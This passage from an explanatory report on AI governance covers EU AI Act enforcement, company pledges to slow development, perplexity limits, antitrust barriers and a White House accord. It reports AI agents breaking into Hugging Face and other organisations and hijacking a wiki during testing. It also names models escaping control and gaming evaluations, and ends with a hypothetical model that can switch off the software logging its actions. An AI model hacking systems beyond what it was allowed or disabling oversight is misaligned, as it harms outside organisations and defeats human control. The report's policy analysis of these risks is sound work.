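The AI Office has sole authority to enforce these rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Europe's data protection law leaves enforcement to national authorities in 27 countries, and some of those authorities have been slow and understaffed.

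The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with help from independent experts, and require access to the source code. Draft procedural rules would extend that access to the model's parameters, according to the law firm CMS. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case.

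The European Commission prefers to begin with private talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers only if the talks fail.

Losing the European market of about 450 million people would be expensive, but a company could keep training the same model in Texas and selling it everywhere else. A developer could also avoid most of the Act by never offering its best model in Europe.

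Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can fine a company up to the same amount for refusing to hand over information or giving misleading answers.

Take Alphabet, Google's parent company, which reported revenue of about $402.8 billion for 2025. Its maximum fine on that basis would be:

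0.03 × $402.8 billion ≈ $12.1 billion

That is about €10.7 billion at 2025's average exchange rate. Christoph gives a more cautious figure of over €9 billion. The calculation uses all of Alphabet's revenue, including advertising, even though most of that revenue has little to do with selling AI models.

The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with less than €500 million in annual revenue. For larger companies, the maximum fine is about 11 days of revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could pay up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

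Fines this large give companies a strong reason to comply with requests for documents. They do less to discourage racing, because the Act, like the state laws, does not forbid it as long as the company can defend its own judgement that the risks are acceptable. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's defence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

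### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began using its formal powers within weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in early September that the Commission had questioned selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests without naming the companies. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control. Virkkunen told the panel that the Commission's questions covered whether developers ran models in environments the models could not break out of.

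Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. One inquiry concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the other an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

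On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only asked for information and was "currently assessing" the replies, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. At that point the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine against either company.

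OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that a fine for what happened then would be retroactive. It would not have that defence if it gave misleading answers to the Commission's questions in October.

A formal investigation could also take years. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law against Musk's social network X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. At that speed, a case opened now would end in late 2028.

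So far the Act has done more to get companies to disclose information than to restrain them. OpenAI reported its agents' takeover of the German wiki to the Commission, even though nobody had shown measurable harm and it was unclear which duty applied, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has also published an explanation of how its safety practices match the code. The Commission is not publicly known to have delayed or blocked a frontier model.

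### Whether the Act covers tests inside a company

The case against OpenAI may depend on Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The legislators wanted to protect scientific freedom and let companies experiment without regulatory paperwork. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a research model that OpenAI never released. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the German think tank cep, Küsters therefore concludes that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

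The Commission could cite Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale, and the code, which extends this duty to the period before release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is strongest for a model the company later sells. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the duty does not apply to a model the company never sells.

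The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. One could say that the test became a real-world one when the agents got out and attacked real computers. MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, reported that it was unclear how this exclusion would apply to an escape. The wording seems to favour the companies, because the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to collect data. Legislators had deliberate trials in mind, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to reach Hugging Face.

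The Commission could instead focus on GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack, which was about 5% of the activity. If OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe in July, it could not say that the test took place before the model reached the market. This case would be narrower, but it would avoid the argument over unreleased models.

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes a middle position. He argues that the Act begins to apply when a company puts a model to use internally, even if the company never sells it, but that testing before then is exempt. He relies partly on Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product for others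 and do not affect people's rights.

A developer whose staff use a model only in San Francisco could also claim to be outside the rules, unless people in Europe use the model's output. Under the Act, a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is "in the Union".

A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that a company builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly and compares it with the EU's chemicals law, which treats work as scientific research only if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, 1,200 agents with a route to the internet would be unlikely to qualify, though a court interpreting the AI Act need not follow that law.

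These distinctions matter because a model can be dangerous long before a company sells it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Developers often use their most capable models internally first, including to build the next generation. If the exemption lasts until release, a developer could use a model to do much of the company's AI research without any duty under EU law to assess the danger. California's SB 53 partly avoids this problem because it expressly covers risks from internal use.

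Lawmakers and lawyers were already asking in September whether the EU should amend the Act to cover models still in testing. The EU can move fairly quickly when governments agree. Its most recent amendments took about eight months from proposal to adoption, while a lawsuit over the current wording could take years.

### Criticism from both sides

Chatham House, a London think tank, calls the code of practice "highly contested and non-binding" and says it is vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. It thinks the EU is retreating from safety towards competitiveness, partly because European governments fear American retaliation. That fear has some basis. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. After the Commission fined X, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the platform law,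 from entering the country. A fine of several hundred million dollars against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

The regulator is also small. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A study by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for general-purpose models alone. The AI Office has to supervise every frontier developer that sells in Europe, whereas Wijk and colleagues had only one incident to investigate and still gave most of the reading to AI agents. Chatham House compares the €1 billion set aside for the Act with the $527 billion that large computing companies were expected to invest in 2026, but inspecting a model costs far less than building one, so the staff numbers are better evidence that the regulator is weak.

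Other critics think the Act is too strict. They accuse European policymakers of regulating an industry in which Europe has few leading companies. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay important parts of the Act by two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would hold back European companies in developing and using AI.

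They got much of what they wanted, but not on frontier models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026. The Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also gave medium-sized companies some of the concessions already available to small ones.

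Wilson Sonsini confirms that the Omnibus did not change when the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. Developers still have until August 2027, as under the original Act, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more to supervise, including many AI products whose developer also made the underlying model. Chatham House's term "retreat" therefore describes the changes to the high-risk rules better than those to the frontier rules, though the AI Office's extra work could weaken enforcement of both.

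The frontier rules alone probably impose modest costs on the largest companies, but the costs could be significant for smaller ones. At $2 an hour per H100, the 29-day run on 10,000 chips described earlier, which is just enough to reach the threshold, costs about $14 million. A well-funded European start-up can afford that, but it would then need to pay people to test the model, assess its risks, secure it and answer the AI Office. Google can spread those compliance costs over hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, far more than Mistral has.

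## The companies' promises to slow down

European and American law still lets each developer decide whether its next model is safe enough to train. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which said that it would stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The policy was a voluntary commitment that no law or contract enforced. Anthropic withdrew the promise to stop in February 2026.

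### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to stop training or hold back the release until it had stronger protection against theft and misuse. In May 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help with such weapons. The safeguards were ready in time, so the company did not have to stop.

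In the two-company example, the pledge commits A to slow down even if B races, which is A's worst outcome. Anthropic never fully accepted that risk. The 2024 version of its policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without such safeguards.

The February version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do together. Anthropic says it will delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises regular public reports on the risks of its models.

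Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said at the time that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. The company argued that the least careful developers would then set the pace, while developers that stopped would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It had also found its thresholds hard to apply, because tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one.

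The Next Web wrote that Anthropic had warned about risks to civilisation and then "weakened its safety pledge to keep pace with competitors". Chris Painter of METR, the evaluation group, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. Anthropic's main reason, competition, also applied in 2023. A promise to stop is only useful if the company keeps it while others are racing, and Anthropic dropped its promise before ever having to stop.

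Such policies can be useful even if companies eventually abandon them, because legislators can build on them. California's SB 53 made safety frameworks like Anthropic's compulsory for large developers, but did not include the duty to stop.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In June 2026 Anthropic published a paper saying that a credible pause would require, at a minimum, that each company could check that the others had stopped. "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' open letter mentioned earlier, was published on 28 July and said that the tools for a deliberate slowdown did not yet exist. The signatories asked the American government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". By "the frontier" they meant AI research done by AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they warned of "a real risk" that such research would outrun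 people's ability to understand or control the results.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the letter's aim as building the means to slow down in case that became necessary; the letter does not ask anyone to slow down. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, and want only to avoid an extreme acceleration. He quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

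*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), is a copy of the list of signatories saved on the first day. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, or 47%, while Google, a far larger company, employed 191. OpenAI employed 330 and Meta 62. Amodei and Kaplan signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

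The companies gave up nothing by signing, but their leaders would now find it harder to claim that only outsiders wanted a way to slow down. Politicians could also cite the letter. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed it on 4 August but went further, calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

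### Two training pauses and a three-step plan

OpenAI had paused part of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed a similar pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one involving unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model.

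Both companies paused in response to accidents, and each decided for itself what to stop and for how long. Still, the pauses weaken Anthropic's argument in February that stopping alone would help nobody. Six months later, although it had given up its obligation to pause, Anthropic stopped some of its training on its own because it thought doing so would make its models safer.

On 12 September Amodei published his plan for pacing, which has three steps:

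1. Each frontier developer gives embedded outside evaluators employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, which lets outsiders check a slowdown but does not itself slow anything. The second and third steps depend on rivals and governments. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time to learn how to make models behave as intended. He wrote that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" for that work.

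Altman and Musk agreed with him in public, and Hassabis had already offered conditional support for a pause. In stag hunt terms, such statements should raise *q*, the probability each company assigns to the others slowing down, but only slightly, because a company that intended to keep racing would lose nothing by making them.

### The measures of 30 November

Amodei (2026) went further in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed principles for federal legislation and announced several steps that Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, led with one of these steps, a delay to the company's next model.

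Anthropic had put off pretraining that model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's parameters before starting, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

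The other main measure concerns recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it can still use older models for that research. Amodei called the wait an experiment and suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its scenarios of rapid AI progress, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

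The project's model treats AI research as a loop. Human researchers, AI models and computing power for experiments produce better training methods. Those methods, with more chips, produce more capable models, which then do a larger share of the research. The forecasters estimate a measure's effect by comparing when a given level of ability arrives with and without it. The inputs are uncertain, so they get a wide range of answers and report the median.

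Delaying one training run by six weeks sets research back by only two or three days because the rest of the research continues. Suppose the delayed model would have made Anthropic's research 6% faster (an invented figure). By working without it for 42 days, the company loses 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. The run that starts in January can also use whatever the researchers have learned since November. Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the delay.

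The 14-day wait should achieve more, because it would apply again to each new model. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to calculate the effect on superintelligence. Another proposal from the AI Futures Project, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would limit computing power instead. Companies would publish how they use their chips, have an independent auditor check the figures, and devote at most 15% of their computing power to making AI more capable. The rest could serve customers or support safety research.

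| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
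| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | Period of very rapid self-improvement | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

By these estimates, even the 60-day wait that Amodei wants required by law would gain about four months, well short of the year or two he hopes for. Gould and Bostock explain that research would continue with the best older model, which is only slightly behind the new one. The estimates for waiting periods also assume that the waits apply the whole time AI is taking over its own research, whereas Anthropic has announced only an experiment.

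All the figures in the table come from the AI Futures Project or its forecasting model, so they do not independently confirm one another. Lifland and his colleagues also want a much stricter policy, in which AI research would pause as soon as possible and the United States would then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. They think making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead. But the estimate for the six-week delay is low because Anthropic delayed one training run and kept doing research, not because of the forecasters' politics.

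### A limit measured by perplexity

Amodei's second step needs a measure that competing companies can share. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing models by their perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Suppose a test text continues with two tokens, and the model had given the first a 50% chance and the second 12.5%. Its perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities:

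1 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.125) = 4

On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. As the scores fell, the typical probability that these models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability reaches about 50%, but he does not know what they will be. He thinks a new burst of progress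 in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

He therefore wants developers to commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed limits that companies would agree on and revise over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

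A limit on loss would fix a weakness of the compute thresholds in the Sanders–Casar bill and the EU's AI Act, which allow ever more capable models as training methods improve. If a better method lets a developer reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the computing power, a limit at 0.70 will still cover the model, which a compute threshold may miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. He also credits OpenAI with giving up something valuable by letting competitors see how good its pretraining is.

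Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to basing a limit on it.

Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write code or solve scientific problems by having it attempt tasks and learn from the results. Loss measures the model before this stage, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they do research or break into computers.

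His second objection is that companies could game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If tokens containing Z make up 1% of the test text, and the model gives each of them a chance of one in ten trillion, its loss on those tokens is about 30. If its loss on everything else is 0.65, its average loss is about 0.94. By this measure it would look slightly worse than GPT-4, although it could do almost any task. An auditor who examined the training could catch such a crude trick, but subtler ones would be harder to find.

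Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would push companies to spend more on reinforcement learning, where it would not apply. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence on how much progress could continue that way. Among open-weight models (those anyone can download) whose pretraining was equally good, scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that those companies may differ, and the limit would probably slow progress less if they moved their best researchers to reinforcement learning.

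Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, one that splits it into 130 tokens scores 0.92 per token, while one that splits it into 180 scores 0.67 and would break a minimum of 0.70. Companies could solve this by measuring loss per character on the same secret test text. The exclusion of reinforcement learning is harder to fix, which is why Larsen and colleagues see a perplexity limit as a useful part of a wider scheme but weaker than other proposals.

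### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Even if the companies settled on a measure, American law might forbid them to agree on a limit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their benefits, and judge most others case by case. A company convicted of a criminal violation can be fined up to $100 million, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

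Companies could usually share safety research, accident reports and testing methods legally, provided they did not also share prices or release dates. Common safety standards are often legal too if they are open to every developer and are not used to shut out rivals. An agreement to delay new models would slow AI most directly, but it also carries the most legal risk. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers would have to wait for better products, and a court could treat that as a limit on output.

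A 1978 Supreme Court decision would make it difficult for the companies to defend themselves by saying they were protecting the public. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that competitors cannot defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and that only Congress can make an exception. AI companies that blamed the race for poor safety would be making much the same argument.

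Governments have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 American carmakers settled a federal lawsuit over an alleged conspiracy to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Those agreements made products worse for the public, whereas pacing is supposed to make them safer. That difference might persuade European regulators, who can exempt some agreements that benefit consumers, more easily than American judges, who are bound by the 1978 decision.

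Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The July letter also directed its request to Washington. Competitors may lobby the government together, so antitrust law did not bar the letter itself.

The government could protect an agreement from antitrust law in several ways. Congress could pass an exemption. The Justice Department could say in advance that it did not intend to sue, though customers could still do so. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The federal government used that power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. All of these options would require the government to at least accept a slowdown.

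State politicians cannot provide this protection. If a company joined the pacing framework that state legislators called for in September, it would still need a defence under federal law.

Antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down alone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause in which one leading company would stop its capabilities work, move those researchers to safety and products, and start again if its rivals did not follow. In a stag hunt, this lets a company test whether the others will cooperate without risking everything. Irving admits that the condition makes it harder for a company to commit, because it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions. The condition could also create a legal risk. Parallel decisions are lawful, but if a company publicly offered to slow down if others did, and they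 accepted, a judge might see that as an agreement.

### How much the companies have given up

Amodei described the six-week delay as "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate, which concerns when dangerous AI arrives rather than Anthropic's position against its rivals. Customers may switch to a competitor whose new model comes out first. But if the delay sets Anthropic's research back only two or three days, its technical lead shrinks by only that much, and the main cost is the revenue from selling a better model six weeks earlier. Some companies would not give that up, but it is a small sacrifice compared with what Anthropic said in 2023 it was prepared to make.

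In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where readers argued over the delay. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay.

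The 14-day wait met harsher criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's first plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. If six more generations of Claude are enough to reach extremely dangerous abilities, as he supposes, the waits would add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because the older models would keep working.

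Amodei's defence is that one company's example can spread. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This requires no agreement between competitors, so it avoids the antitrust problem. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the effect is real but objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race by trying to lead it. Companies can also copy a practice that requires little sacrifice more easily than one that would lose them their lead, so competition for recruits is more likely to spread evaluators and short waits than long pauses.

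Anthropic's proposals fit poorly with the suspicion that these promises are meant to head off regulation. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. As Mowshowitz notes, he also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes any rule that would shield a company from lawsuits just because it complied with AI legislation. A company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for all of this. But a company risks little by asking for laws that Congress is unlikely to pass, and whatever Amodei intends, legislators who would rather not act could cite a voluntary delay as proof that the industry is policing itself.

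The measures are therefore best seen as real but small. Anthropic has accepted some commercial cost and OpenAI has published information that helps its rivals, but neither has accepted a limit it cannot later withdraw. In the two-company example, the penalty *F* for breaking these promises is mostly damage to a company's reputation, and Anthropic accepted that damage in February. Anthropic's next pretraining run will be an early test. The company delayed it because its security and alignment did not meet the standard it wanted, and it said the delay would last at least six weeks. If they still fall short in January, Anthropic will have to either delay the run again or go ahead without meeting its standard, and its embedded evaluators would be in a position to know which it chose.

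## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies made another set of voluntary promises, this time jointly at the White House. President Donald Trump also signed the document, although within hours of starting his second term in January 2025 he had revoked an order by Joe Biden that required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. In June 2025, his Commerce Department renamed the federal AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

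### How the White House came to test models

Concerns about computer security changed the administration's approach. In the spring of 2026, an Anthropic model's skill at finding software flaws led officials and AI companies into deeper talks about oversight, RTTNews reported. Such a model can help defenders repair flaws, but it can also help attackers break into banks and power companies. Even officials who disliked regulation could want to see it before the public did.

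In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early versions of their models to assess before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements with the institute in 2024.

Trump planned to go further with an executive order, but in late May he postponed the signing ceremony because he feared the policy could weaken America's technological lead. The order he signed on 2 June lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The shorter period delays developers less as they compete with rivals, but gives testers only a third of the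 time. The order also encourages developers to give some operators of critical infrastructure early access, so they can look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the model.

The government could also act without a developer's consent, as its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed that month. A developer thinking of skipping the voluntary tests had to consider that officials might restrict its own model too.

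On 3 and 4 August, officials met companies to discuss a detailed framework for the tests. Goryachev (2026) reported in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that a classified threshold determines which models are advanced enough to test. The administration also kept the rest of the framework private. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

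Some of the secrecy is defensible. If officials revealed exactly which hacking skills they test for, a developer could train a model to do badly on those tests, and foreign governments would learn what worries American agencies most. But these risks do not explain why the public could not know who runs the tests or what happens to a model that fails.

### Trump and Sacks on slowing down

Amodei published his plan for pacing AI on 12 September, and Trump rejected a slowdown the next day. Trump's reasons, then and later that month, were mainly about winning the AI race, because he thinks the country with the best AI will dominate. He has also promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution.

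This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but Amodei had also proposed seeking an agreement with China. If Chinese competition is the reason to keep going, a deal that bound China would remove it. Trump rejected that option too. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported this on 2 October, about a week after he and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. He may expect China to cheat, but he will not find out whether inspectors could catch the cheating unless he explores an agreement.

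David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, took a more permissive line, saying that companies could slow down voluntarily but should get neither an antitrust waiver nor a government process for approving models. There are reasonable grounds for opposing both. A waiver could let the richest companies decide together when customers get better products, and an approval process could favour companies with large legal departments.

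Together, though, the refusals mean that a company can lawfully slow down only on its own, at the risk of falling behind its rivals. To slow down jointly, the companies would need either permission to make a binding agreement or a government that imposes the same limit on all of them.

### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page of text and one page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft, which had joined the May testing agreements, is among them.

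The accord's title can mislead because, on the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The accord therefore concerns present-day frontier models and does not address whether anyone should build AI that outperforms humans at everything.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" set up four layers of control:

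| Layer | Who is responsible | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Staff who train and run the models | Monitor capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks; prevent models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways |
| Internal audit | A team inside the company | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems found |
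| Outside review | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes the problems |

The wording about hacking is a response to incidents that summer. By then Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

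The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump's signature would not protect them from antitrust law if they later agreed on release dates. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had acted together to keep petrol prices high, and ruled that federal officials could not have given them immunity by tolerating the scheme.

The layers resemble the checks that American law requires on listed companies' accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. But for accounts, the committee must hire the auditor, the company must publish the auditor's opinion, and a federal board inspects the auditors. The terms that Mascellino describes include no comparable requirements. They give nobody outside the company a say in choosing the auditor, so each company will presumably choose and pay its own.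 Reports go to the directors, and nobody has to publish them or send them to the government. There is no deadline for the first audit, no agency to enforce the terms and no penalty for ignoring them.

Several layers of checking also help less than they seem to if they depend on the same information. Suppose the control staff, the internal auditors and the outside auditor each miss 30% of serious faults. If they miss them independently, only 0.3³, or 2.7%, escape all three. Now suppose that 10% of faults leave no trace in the company's logs, and that everyone relies on those logs. All of those faults get through, along with 2.7% of the rest, for a total of about 12.4%. Adding more auditors who read the same logs could not bring the total below 10%. An outside evaluator therefore needs to be able to run its own tests, but the terms let the company decide how much access to give.

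### A serious fault in an unreleased model

Suppose an outside auditor finds, three weeks before a planned release, that a new model can switch off the software that records its actions. The company's engineers already use the model to write code.

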